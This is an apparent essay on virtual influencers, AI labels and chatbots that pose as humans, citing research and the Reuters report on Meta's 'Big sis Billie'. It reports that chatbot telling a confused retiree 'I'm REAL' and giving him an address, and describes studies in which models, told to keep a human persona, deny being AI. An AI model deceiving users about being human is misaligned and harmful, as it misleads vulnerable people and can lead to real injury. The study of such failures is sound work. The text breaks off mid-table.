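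The Zurich researchers' software posed as a rape survivor to readers who believed it. Brud's character had already admitted she wasn't human, but her claim to have suffered still caused offence. Admitting that a character is fictional therefore does not settle what suffering she may claim.

### Characters nobody could mistake for people

Other virtual celebrities didn't need to tell followers they were artificial, because their appearance made it obvious. Hatsune Miku, a Japanese singer with a synthesised voice and enormous turquoise pigtails, appeared in 2007. Lu, a cartoonish saleswoman, began presenting products for the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza on YouTube in 2009. Noonoouri, a fashion model designed by the German artist Joerg Zuber, has the head and eyes of a doll. The Italian design magazine Domus argues that fans love Miku and Lu because they are "openly fake". It cites no survey,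 but both characters show that an audience can become attached to a character without first being confused about what it is.

Lu usually goes by Lu of Magalu, which includes the shop's nickname, so followers learn who she works for when they learn her name. They can't learn this about Noonoouri from her eyes or about Miku from her hair. Lu also does more than describe products. She published her first emotional post when Brazil went out of the 2018 World Cup, and she has shown more personality since. Her followers can share her disappointment and still know that a retailer is speaking.

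An ethics essay from Loyola University Chicago makes a similar distinction in fashion advertising between obvious avatars and computer-generated models that pose as humans. Lightning, the heroine of a video game series, gave an "interview" in which she said a designer's collection had struck her like a bolt of lightning. The essay calls the statement ridiculous but accepts that she was obviously an avatar.

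People can mistake photorealistic characters for humans, especially when they see the characters outside their own profiles. Tsioukantana first saw Miquela in a Calvin Klein video, kissing the model Bella Hadid, and thought both were human. She noticed that Miquela's skin was unnaturally perfect only when the camera closed in. Miquela had told her followers what she was a year before the video came out, but that didn't help someone who had never seen her account.

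A clear label can prevent that mistake, but people may still object to the character. In December 2024 Mahindra Racing, a team in the electric-car championship Formula E, introduced an AI-generated influencer called Ava and said openly that she was AI. Critics asked why a team in a sport with so few women had invented a woman instead of hiring one, and Mahindra dropped Ava within days.

Tilly Norwood drew similar objections in 2025. Her creator, the Dutch performer and producer Eline Van der Velden, presented her as an AI actress and said that talent agents were interested. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA replied that she was a computer-generated character, not an actor, and that her makers had used software trained on performers' work without their permission. In both disputes, people objected to the lost work, and nobody complained of having been fooled. Better disclosure would only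 have given critics more reasons to object.

### What followers write, and what they believe

Researchers have tried to find out what followers think of these characters, mostly by reading the followers' comments. For *Is it real or not?* (2025), Thompson, Igarashi and colleagues chose the ten virtual influencers on Instagram that they thought looked most human. They copied 57,086 comments from 573 posts by hand and sorted them into themes.

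Many commenters were confused, and one asked somebody to explain "what is CG and CGI please". Others mocked anyone who showed affection to a "robot". But the most common comments were heart emojis, and 523 comments contained some version of "I love you". Commenters almost always addressed the character as "you", including when they were abusive. They seldom praised the artists' skill and never showed deep affection for the people who had made the pictures. Of the 238 hostile "sick" emojis, 236 appeared under female characters.

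The researchers concluded that users treat these characters as having minds and feelings, but their second study makes that less certain. In November 2022 they used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 500 people who said they followed a virtual influencer. They asked each person to name a favourite and checked the answer against a database. Many named a human. These people may have been confused about whom they followed, or may have claimed to follow a virtual influencer to get paid. Only 209 people remained after this and other checks.

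The survey used five-point scales, with 3 as neutral. Followers leaned towards disagreeing that the character could feel remorse, guilt or shame, with an average of 2.45, but their average rating for the pleasure they got from the character was 3.80. The commenters and the survey respondents were different people, but together the results suggest that someone can write "I love you" to a character and still tell a researcher that they doubt it feels anything, which fits McGonigal's idea of performed belief.

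The same survey is one of the few with direct questions about followers' trust. Agreement that the character was trustworthy, honest and principled averaged 3.26, slightly above neutral. People who agreed more strongly tended to feel closer to the character and enjoy it more. Since the researchers asked everything at once, they couldn't tell whether trust produced the closeness or the other way round. The answers are also hard to interpret, because a follower may find Miquela honest as a character, as readers find Jane Eyre honest, without trusting the company behind her.

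In *Sponsorship Disclosure in Virtual Influencer Marketing*, Looi, Kim and E (2025) studied how followers respond when a virtual influencer discloses a sponsor. They used sentiment analysis software to classify the tone of 48,147 comments. The comments came from Miquela's posts, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *When Virtual Influencers Disclose Sponsorships* (2025). Comments were more positive under posts that disclosed a sponsor. But in an online experiment with 159 people, those who saw a post without a sponsor were more likely to engage with it and to respond to Miquela as if they knew her.

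The experiment is better evidence of what a sponsor label does than the data from the real account, because the researchers controlled what people saw. Sponsored posts on the real account may have had better pictures or more famous guests. Neither part of the study tested what happens when followers learn that Miquela is artificial. Commenters were confused about that whether or not the post named a sponsor, so a paid-partnership label evidently did not clear it up.

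*Real Talk, Virtual Faces* compares virtual influencers with human ones. For the study, Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan collected 69,498 English YouTube comments. They paired Miquela and two other virtual performers with human channels of similar size and subject, and used software to label each comment's tone and topics.

| Share of comments | Virtual | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in tone | 66.9% | 76.6% |
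| Negative in tone | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| About artificial identity | 18.4% | 0.5% |
| Criticising authenticity | 6.2% | 3.7% |

Nearly a fifth of the comments on the virtual channels concerned the performer's artificiality, and about a quarter of those were negative. Many of these viewers knew or suspected what they were watching and weren't upset about it.

The researchers' more striking claim is that comments about appearance formed reliable patterns with positive tone only for virtual influencers, though such comments were about equally common in both groups. This difference may be a product of the method. To count as a pattern, a combination had to make a positive comment at least 1.2 times as likely as usual. Because human influencers received more positive comments overall, a combination had to be positive about 92 per cent of the time to qualify for them, but only about 80 per cent of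 the time for virtual ones. In the checks they report, the researchers varied their other thresholds but not this one.

They also found that 80.6 per cent of comments about mental health on the virtual channels were negative, against 42.1 per cent on the human ones. This does not show that viewers were hostile to the characters, let alone that they distrusted them, because a program that classifies comments by tone may label both an attack on the character and a viewer's description of her own depression as negative.

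All three collections of comments, like the fan forums that McGonigal and Janes studied, omit people who felt cheated and left without commenting. Operators can also delete comments they dislike. Even a complete set of honest comments would mainly show what people were willing to say in front of other fans. It could not show whether they recognised an advertisement or would have followed the character if they had known who ran it.

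### From a studio to a single laptop

Brud employed photographers, writers and graphics artists to keep Miquela going, while the medical student who invented Emily Hart used Google's Gemini. One person can now produce a convincing face in an afternoon, so an operator no longer needs investors or a story for the press about where the character came from.

Mia Zelu appeared on Instagram in March 2025, introduced by her "sister" Ana, who was also AI-generated and had been posting since early 2024. That July, Mia posted courtside pictures from Wimbledon and asked followers for their favourite match. The post drew more than 16,000 likes, and many commenters admired her "natural beauty", according to TimesLIVE's *AI-generated influencers are here and they look real* (2025). An invented relative makes a character seem to have a life outside her own account. Amina Arraf, an earlier invented character,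 had a "cousin" who announced her kidnapping.

Such characters can also earn good money. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that Aitana López, a photorealistic Spanish model created by Rubén Cruz, has published paid posts for Adidas, Tiffany and YSL and earns up to $11,500 a month. Her makers don't have to pay for flights or rely on a human model to turn up.

In June 2026, an investigation by *The Guardian* found that brands had begun using AI-generated influencers to promote products on social media (PYMNTS, *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media*, 2026). Unlike a paid human influencer, who can try a face cream before promoting it, an AI-generated influencer such as Tilda has never used anything she recommends.

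Instagram relies on operators to switch on its AI label. Ciani Sciolla warns that they have a reason not to, and some evidence supports this. In a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* found that disclosure reduced clicks on links, particularly when the influencer looked highly realistic. Viewers are also least able to recognise highly realistic influencers as virtual without a label.

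## What do experiments show about labelling something as AI?

An operator who leaves Instagram's AI label switched off probably gets more clicks. In the field experiment for *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, Meixian Wang, Jaehwuen Jung and Ravi Bapna varied how human a virtual influencer looked and whether 1.8 million consumers were told it was AI. More human-looking characters attracted more engagement, but disclosure also reduced their three-second video plays and link clicks the most.

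People can't learn much about a character's honesty in three seconds, so the fall in three-second plays shows that people scrolled on, but is little evidence of whether they would have trusted the character later. In a separate online experiment, the researchers traced the lost engagement to "expectation violation": people had expected a human, and learning otherwise gave them negative feelings. A character who is visibly not human, such as the rabbit-eared Guggimon, doesn't create that expectation.

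### What a 31.5 per cent fall means

The IAB, an advertising trade body, uses the main figure from a different study to argue against labelling every use of AI, according to Rijo (2026) in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*.

*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, compared advertisements made by human experts, expert advertisements modified by AI, and advertisements made from scratch by AI. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the advertisements AI made from scratch raised the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, by up to 19 per cent over the experts' work. AI's changes to the experts' advertisements made no significant difference. Telling consumers about the AI cut the rate by 31.5 per cent.

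This fall is relative to the click rate of the experts' advertisements, according to HackerNoon's *Surprising Study Reveals the Right Way to Use Visual AI in Advertising*. Converting it into clicks requires a base rate. *AI Disguise*, a study of a display-advertising platform, covers 116 million clicks on more than 16 billion showings, or about seven clicks per thousand showings. At that rate, an expert's advertisement shown 100,000 times would get 700 clicks, and a labelled AI advertisement about 480. The difference of 220 clicks is 0.22 per cent of the showings.

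The comparison with experts may understate the label's effect. Without a label, the AI advertisement might have got 19 per cent more clicks than the expert's, or about 830. In that case, the label reduced clicks by 350, or 42 per cent. That is an upper estimate, because 19 per cent was the best result and may not apply to the advertisements that carried the label.

*AI Disguise* found that advertisements with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with human-made images only if the AI images did not "look like AI", so leaving off the label doesn't always preserve clicks.

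The figures also don't show that people who didn't click were worse off. A shopper who wants a recommendation from someone who has worn the coat has good reason not to click once she learns that Tilda Rask never has. Another shopper may pass up an excellent coat because she dislikes AI pictures. Each counts as one lost click, so a regulator can't tell from the 31.5 per cent whether the label helped people choose or put them off for no good reason.

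### Why people lose interest

*AI labels reduce social media engagement*, by Sørensen, describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School that come closer to an explanation. Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer showed almost 700 people posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The content was otherwise identical. The table shows the fall in emotional engagement, in percentage points, compared with the human label.

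| Kind of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 | 46 |
| Informational, such as an explanation of a product feature | 13 | 27 |

Wessel's explanation is that people use social media to connect with other people, so they react more strongly when an emotional post no longer seems to come from a person. An AI label would hurt a post of Tilda's thoughts on walking alone in a gale more than one about the waterproof rating of her coat.

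The same researchers tried showing the label only after people had seen an emotional post. The delay reduced the loss for AI-enhanced posts by about 13 points but made no difference for fully AI-generated ones, and Wessel suspects that people felt deceived. This is discouraging for an operator who hopes to win an audience before disclosing the AI. But the experiment doesn't rule out the kind of reveal that works in a story, because a single post has no plot for the reveal to resolve.

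*Made with AI* (2025) suggests that people can lose interest without feeling cheated. The paper combines an analysis of engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced AI labels with six preregistered experiments, whose plans were fixed in advance. Labels reduced engagement because they made people think the creator had put in less effort, which weakened their parasocial connection, the one-sided bond a follower has with a creator. Lower perceived quality and fear of manipulation did not explain the drop. Disclosures that signalled more effort reduced engagement less. If that holds for virtual influencers, Brud might have done better to credit its artists and writers than to invent a robot.

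### Trust in people who disclose

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran thirteen preregistered experiments on trust for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Several thousand people judged supervisors, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, and they consistently put less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports some of the drops in trust: 16 per cent for a professor who used AI for grading, 18 per cent for firms whose advertisements disclosed it to investors, and 20 per cent for graphic designers.

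Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less, but still fell, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann explain this in terms of legitimacy, the perception that someone is acting properly for their role. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three judgements that people make in turn. In its example, a human resources manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may think that this isn't how people normally do the job, then that she is making less effort, and then that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement. An experiment with written scenarios found this sequence, and a second experiment confirmed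 it.

Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, notes that students trusted a teacher who used AI for grading less than one who used a teaching assistant, so delegating work does not seem to be the problem in itself. She also quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trust a human who discloses AI help less than an AI agent that does the same task alone. They attribute this to confusion about the human's role. An openly artificial character might avoid that part of the loss of trust, since few customers think Lu of Magalu is neglecting work she ought to do herself. But these experiments tested people and organisations, and the critics of Mahindra's Ava did think a woman should have had her job.

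The researchers measured the falls in trust against saying nothing, which leaves people to assume that a human did the work. A professor who says nothing may keep the students' trust only because they don't know about the AI. The professor may see a 16 per cent fall as a penalty for honesty, but the students might say they had given that trust by mistake. Mistaken trust can't be the whole explanation, because disclosure reduced trust even among people who already knew about the AI.

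### Disclosing or being found out

*The transparency dilemma* also tested what happens when a third party exposes the use of AI. Trust fell further than it did after a voluntary admission, and Schilke told Ober that this was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

An operator who cares only about being trusted may still do better by staying silent, because silence loses no trust if nobody finds out. If disclosure loses *D* points of trust, exposure loses *E* and the chance of exposure is *p*, silence loses *p* × *E* points on average. Silence therefore preserves more trust whenever *p* is smaller than *D*/*E*. If, for example, disclosure loses 16 points and exposure loses 24, an operator with a one-in-three chance of being caught loses an average of 8 points by staying silent, compared with 16 by disclosing. Disclosure becomes the better choice only when the chance of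 exposure is greater than two in three.

A continuing character is much more likely to be exposed than the single pieces of work in these experiments. A designer delivers one logo, but Tilda posts every week, and her followers may compare her photographs, search for her harbour or ask a real pilot about her. If she has a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, her cumulative chance passes two in three after 22 months. Horse_ebooks lasted two years under Jacob Bakkila, and Bree lasted three months.

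The sum also leaves out the followers, who can lose by a successful concealment even though the operator doesn't.

### How much to say

If disclosure reduces trust, operators will look for ways to limit the loss, such as making the disclosure less noticeable. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) tested this in two experiments with 245 and 429 American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram. Participants found virtual influencers with a prominent disclosure less credible than either human influencers or virtual ones with a subtle disclosure. The loss of credibility in turn worsened their attitude to the brand and made them less inclined to buy.

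A subtle notice may do advertisers less harm because fewer people take it in, in which case it discloses almost nothing. Wessel told Sørensen that many platforms' labels are easy to overlook and cited Meta's own figures, which show that about 0.006 per cent of users, or six in 100,000, engaged with its AI labels.

Operators can also change how much a notice explains. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave forty people short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had a single line such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool," and others had a paragraph listing what the AI had done, with a statement that humans had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

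Readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, and could spend a token to see its source. The researchers falsely told them that tokens were limited. At the end of each session, readers decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

The detailed disclosure lowered trust ratings and subscriptions, but the one-line disclosure did not. Both led participants to check sources more, and the detailed one had the larger effect. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred the one-line version wanted a way to open the details.

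The researchers treated source-checking as a sign of lower trust, but participants said in interviews that they had checked mainly because a topic interested them, with trust as the second reason. Checking the source also protects a reader better than just thinking less of the article. Even the single line increased source-checking, without a visible loss of trust, but with only forty participants the study could easily have missed a small loss.

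The detailed notices also disclosed more AI use. For the lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned an extra layer in the editing process, while the paragraph-long notice mentioned structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional uses of AI more than to the length of the notice.

*How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) studies people spending their own money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which has required creators since August 2023 to explain how their projects use AI. Wang and Liang compared the results of AI projects before and after the rule, using other projects as a control group. They estimate that the rule reduced the money AI projects raised by 39.8 per cent and the number of backers by 23.9 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the average pledge also fell, by about 21 per cent.

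The control group accounts for anything that affected all of Kickstarter, but not for any growing dislike of AI during the same period, which would have hurt only AI projects. The rule may therefore not have caused all of the harm to those projects.

Projects lost more when AI did more of the work or the disclosure was very enthusiastic, and less when the disclosure was specific and sounded authentic. Wang and Liang checked these patterns in four online experiments, using a language model to rewrite real Kickstarter disclosures and reverse one quality at a time. Very enthusiastic disclosures made people suspect "AI washing" (deceptive claims about AI) and then doubt the creator's competence. Specific disclosures reduced that suspicion and made the creator seem more competent.

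More detailed disclosure therefore lowered trust in the news study but restored some of it on Kickstarter. These results are compatible because Wang and Liang separated the amount of AI in a project from how precisely its creator described it, while the news disclosures changed both together. Wang and Liang's experiments also compared disclosures only with each other, not with having no disclosure. For Tilda's agency, "two people write her replies by day and a language model at night" would probably do better than a paragraph about the magic of AI, though both are likely to get fewer clicks than saying nothing.

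### Liking a disclosure without believing the picture

An audience can approve of a disclosure and still distrust what it describes. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a mock social media feed in which creators credit AI much as a film credits its crew. They can record which tool they used, for what purpose and on which part of a picture. The feed also runs an AI detector and shows how often each creator has disclosed AI use.

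Fifteen viewers each rated nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. In 26 of the 135 ratings, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture's authenticity. Ten viewers gave at least one such rating. For an AI-generated picture of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5 and trust averaged 1.73. One viewer wrote, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less", and said this applied even if the publisher disclosed it.

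LeeYouk suggests that this loss of trust may be appropriate. Someone who learns that a picture of an air strike doesn't show a real event should trust it less as evidence. An operator who hopes disclosure will make an invented scene credible misunderstands its purpose. The credits may have helped viewers judge the creator's reputation, as 11 of the 15 said the profile information did. But all the viewers used the system, so the study can't show how they would have judged the same creators without it.

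Fifteen creators also tried filling in the credits, and some got the facts wrong. One chose "audio cleanup" for three still images. For a picture with no known source, nine creators attached a source image anyway, and three added links to AI conversations about other pictures. The creators were paid to take part and had no evident reason to mislead anyone. A long disclosure gives an honest operator more chances to make a mistake, and viewers may trust the mistake because it is specific.

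### Do labels protect people from persuasion?

A person can doubt a picture and still accept the argument that comes with it. LeeYouk summarises research by Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings about harm discouraged sharing more effectively.

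Those participants were judging misleading posts, whereas Tilda's opinions about coats may be true. The evidence on characters who advertise is mixed. *Will Brands Make it if They Fake it?*, a 2023 study of computer-generated influencers, found that disclosure could make people more aware of an attempt to persuade them. It could also reduce how much they compared their bodies with the influencer's, a direct benefit to viewers that clicks don't measure. But it made them think less of the influencer and the brand. By contrast, Looi and colleagues found no significant role for awareness of persuasion when they tested sponsor labels on a virtual influencer.

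A study by Liu, Mundel and Huddleston, described in Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, adds to the evidence that people respond socially to AI influencers even when they know the influencers are AI.

In the 2026 experiment on hidden chatbot persuasion, an openly persuasive conversation changed people's attitudes even though they knew they were talking to software. This is the clearest warning against relying on an AI label. The experiment can't show whether that knowledge weakened the effect, because no group believed it was talking to a human.

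### What people make of posts without a label

Labels may also change how people see unlabelled content. If a feed marks AI pictures, viewers may assume that unmarked ones are real. LeeYouk cites evidence for this from a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, as intended. But participants also treated the labels as evidence about the claims themselves, becoming more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

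Viewers can reasonably trust unlabelled pictures somewhat more, but how much more depends on what share of AI pictures the platform labels. LeeYouk also cites an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts had identified. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those. Of the 90 unlabelled pictures, 20 are AI-generated. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated has fallen from 30 to 22 per cent, so a viewer who assumes it is a photograph will often be wrong.

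If virtual influencers work the same way, an operator who ignores a labelling rule benefits when others obey it. Lu's label would reduce her clicks and make people more likely to think an unlabelled Tilda is a real woman. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied claims and pictures, and people have other reasons to believe or doubt a character with two years of posts.

Missing labels can also make readers suspicious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4 per cent. The share was 13 of 37 for books about generative AI and 5.7 per cent for gardening books, where the evidence included authors who seemed not to exist. Some reviewers of the same book independently cited specific signs, such as passages that looked like ChatGPT's answers. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic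 writing. The sample deliberately favoured one-star reviews and those that other customers had found most helpful, so the figures don't show how common suspicion is among readers.

Much of this suspicion could fall on real people. Dibia cites six experiments in which participants correctly identified AI-written self-descriptions only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Dibia also cites research showing that when people believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI work, they rate text lower if they think AI wrote it. Reliable labels on characters like Tilda might therefore help a real retired harbour pilot with a stiff prose style, because readers would have less reason to suspect that he was an AI character.

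### Followers who already know

Most of these experiments tested reactions to a post, an article or an advertisement, usually within one session. But followers may see a character hundreds of times, and a label that surprised them at first may become familiar within months. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* acknowledges that nobody knows whether the loss of trust from disclosing AI use will fade as AI becomes more common.

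The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. But in the field experiment with 1.8 million consumers, the harm to engagement reversed among those who had interacted with virtual influencers before. In that group, highly realistic characters with a disclosure drew more engagement than less human-looking ones. Both results would fit the researchers' explanation that violated expectations cause the loss. People who use ChatGPT every day may still expect a professor to grade papers in person, but people who follow virtual influencers no longer expect everyone they see on Instagram to be human.

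The reversal doesn't prove that anyone got used to labels. People with experience of virtual influencers may have liked such characters from the start, and those who disliked them may have stopped watching. To test whether people get used to labels, researchers would have to show the disclosure to a random half of a character's existing followers, then ask both halves over the following months what they believed, whether they felt cheated and what they had bought. Miquela's confession in 2018 could have been such a test, but Brud made it to all her followers at once, and most of it was a fictional story about her being a robot.

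## What changes when a language model plays the character?

Brud's writers composed Miquela's 2018 confession and could read every word before her followers did. An operator who uses a language model to play a character usually can't do that, because the model writes each reply when somebody sends a message. The operator decides the character's personality beforehand and may never read what she says.

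### How an AI character is made

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain how developers turn this program into a conversation partner. Developers put a hidden text before the conversation that, like the opening of a play, introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers and gives a few sample lines. Software then adds the user's message, has the model continue the script as the described speaker, and removes the stage directions so that the user sees only the reply.

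The raincoat company might write a single page about Tilda Rask, saying that she is sixty-one, dislikes drizzle, makes dry jokes and mentions the coat at most once a day. The model generates the rest as it goes.

Most characters also need a memory. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software saves notes, such as a follower's name or the date of his operation, and adds them to the hidden text when he returns. The operator can also connect the model to tools that let it post pictures, send emails or search the web. The page and the notes are ordinary text files, so an operator can move Tilda from one company's model to another's overnight without her followers noticing.

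### Why the character has a home town

If a follower asks Tilda where she grew up, the model will probably name a town even if her page doesn't mention one. Shanahan and colleagues explain that the most likely continuation of the script is what a person of that description would say. Most speakers in the text that models learn from are human, with bodies, families and a fear of dying, so a character the script presents as human acquires these too.

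Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play. They argue that a model can't literally lie, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, though it can play a character who lies. Their argument doesn't excuse the raincoat company, which has intentions and wrote the page.

Their comparison with twenty questions shows how little of the character exists in advance. If a player asks a chatbot to think of an object, it doesn't choose one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, it may name several different objects. Similarly, unless Tilda's page or notes state her birthplace, she doesn't have one until someone asks, and she may tell one follower that she comes from Whitby and another that she comes from Hull.

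Shanahan and colleagues compare a character played by a language model to a performer in improvised theatre, who develops the part in response to what the audience says. A user can push the character, deliberately or by accident, into a role that its designers never planned. Their account mainly concerns models before developers train them further to be helpful and safe, and they say it is unclear how well the account fits afterwards. Commercial characters run on models that have had this training, which usually teaches them to say they are AI.

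The makers of The Beast improvised too, but they were watching their players, and when a player followed one of the actors home, the actor could drop the role. A model can talk to thousands of people at once with nobody from the company watching, so there may be no one to notice if a follower starts to pack a suitcase. A private chat also lacks a forum like the one where players of The Beast could ask one another what was real.

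### One question with two meanings

Suppose a follower spends an evening with Tilda writing a ghost story about a drowned lighthouse keeper. Near the end, he writes that the harbour has gone quiet and asks, "Are you real?" The same words could be part of the story, asking whether Tilda is a ghost too, or a sincere question from a lonely man who has begun to wonder about visiting her.

| Tilda's answer | If he is playing | If he wants to know |
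|---|---|---|
| "Real as the rain on your collar." | The story goes on | He takes it as a yes and looks up trains |
| "I was only ever salt and wiring, my dear." | The story gains a twist | He may think it is part of the ghost story |
| "Is that you asking, or the keeper?" | He loses a little of the mood | He can ask again plainly, but still doesn't know |
| "Outside the story, I'm an AI character run by a raincoat company. Shall we carry on?" | He loses more of the mood | He knows there is nobody to visit |

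The last answer spoils a good moment for the player, while the first could lead the lonely man to travel to meet someone who doesn't exist. If the company thinks misleading the lonely man is a hundred times worse than interrupting the player, Tilda should step out of the story whenever the chance that the person asking is sincere is above about one in a hundred. That chance is a good deal lower if he said at the start of the evening that he knew she was AI and wanted her to stay in character. It is higher if he talks about meeting, money or illness, or asks twice.

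*Disclosure By Design* (2026), by Anna Gausen and colleagues, argues that models should answer explicitly and truthfully whenever a user directly asks what they are. This rule would apply to role-play that the user has chosen as well as to deception. It would sometimes interrupt a game, but only for people who ask.

### Big sis Billie

Thongbue "Bue" Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, asked a Meta character the question in early 2025. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is a Reuters report on his case, based on the chat transcript and interviews with his family. Bue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening for him.

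The character was "Big sis Billie". Meta had deleted its 2023 AI personas in less than a year, including the Billie with Kendall Jenner's face, but it kept a variant of Billie on Facebook Messenger. The variant had a drawing of a different dark-haired woman and the same opening line about being "your older sister and confidante". Bue's first message to her was the letter "T", apparently a typing error.

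The chat gave conflicting signs of what Billie was. A line at the top warned that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under her name in small type. A blue check mark appeared beside her picture, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic.

Bue at first treated Billie as a sister and invited her to visit. Her replies were flirtatious from the start, and she soon said her feelings went beyond sisterly love. He told her he had had a stroke and was confused. When she proposed a meeting, he asked repeatedly whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" she replied. She then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

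On 25 March he set off to catch a train, although Linda had hidden his phone and his daughter Julie had tried to talk him out of going. His son had called the police, who could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. He fell near a car park while hurrying through the dark with his suitcase, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

The role-play account explains the address in the same way as Tilda's birthplace. A woman who invites a man to her flat normally tells him where it is, so the model continued the script with a street and a number. But Shanahan and colleagues had warned two years earlier that role-played acts can have real consequences. Their example was a user who sends real money to a real bank account, and who would take little comfort in learning that the program was only playing a part.

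Julie accepted that a chatbot would tell her father what he wanted to hear. "Which is fine, but why did it have to lie?" she asked. She thought he probably wouldn't have believed in the woman in New York if Billie hadn't claimed to be real. Nobody can be sure, since he also ignored his wife. Still, the notice and the small letters gave him information before he had any doubts, and when he was doubtful enough to ask, Billie gave him a false answer.

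Reuters found that Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict the bots from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet. Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why it allowed chatbots to say they were real. After Reuters asked about the document, the company removed passages that permitted romantic role-play with children but kept those that permitted it with adults. Four months after Bue died, the Billie chatbot invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

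### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic has a rule for this situation in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the clause in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude must never deceive people into thinking that they are talking with a person, and must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while it plays an AI character with a different name. Anthropic adds that its more specific guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, so a guideline for companion apps, for example, could not create an exception.

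The word "sincerely" allows the ghost story. It also requires the model to judge what the user intends from a few lines of text, and the clause doesn't specify how certain that judgment must be.

The *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI's published rules, covers identity in a passage on confidential information. Operators may keep their instructions private, but facts such as the assistant's identity are "typically appropriate to share with the end user". If a user asks about a confidential instruction, the assistant should refuse to answer rather than lie. In OpenAI's example, an operator has banned the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions mention it. The assistant may reply "Sorry, I can't help with that", but a false "No" would violate the rules.

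Refusing to answer works well enough for a banned word, but it would work badly for Bue. Someone who asks a woman whether she is real and hears that she can't discuss it may conclude that she is shy. The passage covers secrets in general and includes no rule for when a model playing a human should drop the role. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified what relationships an assistant may have with teenagers.

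### How often do models admit it?

Several groups have tested whether models follow such principles after an operator gives them a human identity. The models usually don't if the operator has told them to hide that they are AI.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would admit to being AIs when instructed to keep up a human persona. The researchers asked each model five questions that an uneasy person might put to an online partner, repeating each question twenty times. The questions ranged from "Are you a bot?" to a demand that the model admit it was an AI because deceiving people is unethical. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

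The UK's AI Security Institute ran a much larger test, *RealityTest* (2026). Its researchers collected 3,152 questions from people in 49 countries, who wrote or spoke in five languages. They put the direct questions, such as "Are you human or an AI chatbot?", to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing customer service agents, companions, scammers and other roles. The role descriptions did not mention disclosure. The rate at which models disclosed that they were AI ranged from 8 to 92 per cent for text models and from 10 to 57 per cent for speech models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. Google's models were among the lowest, and OpenAI's ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o to 86 per cent for GPT-5.1.

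The researchers then took the three best text models and the three best speech models and changed their instructions.

| Instructions | Answers that admitted to being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| A role to play | 52–78% |
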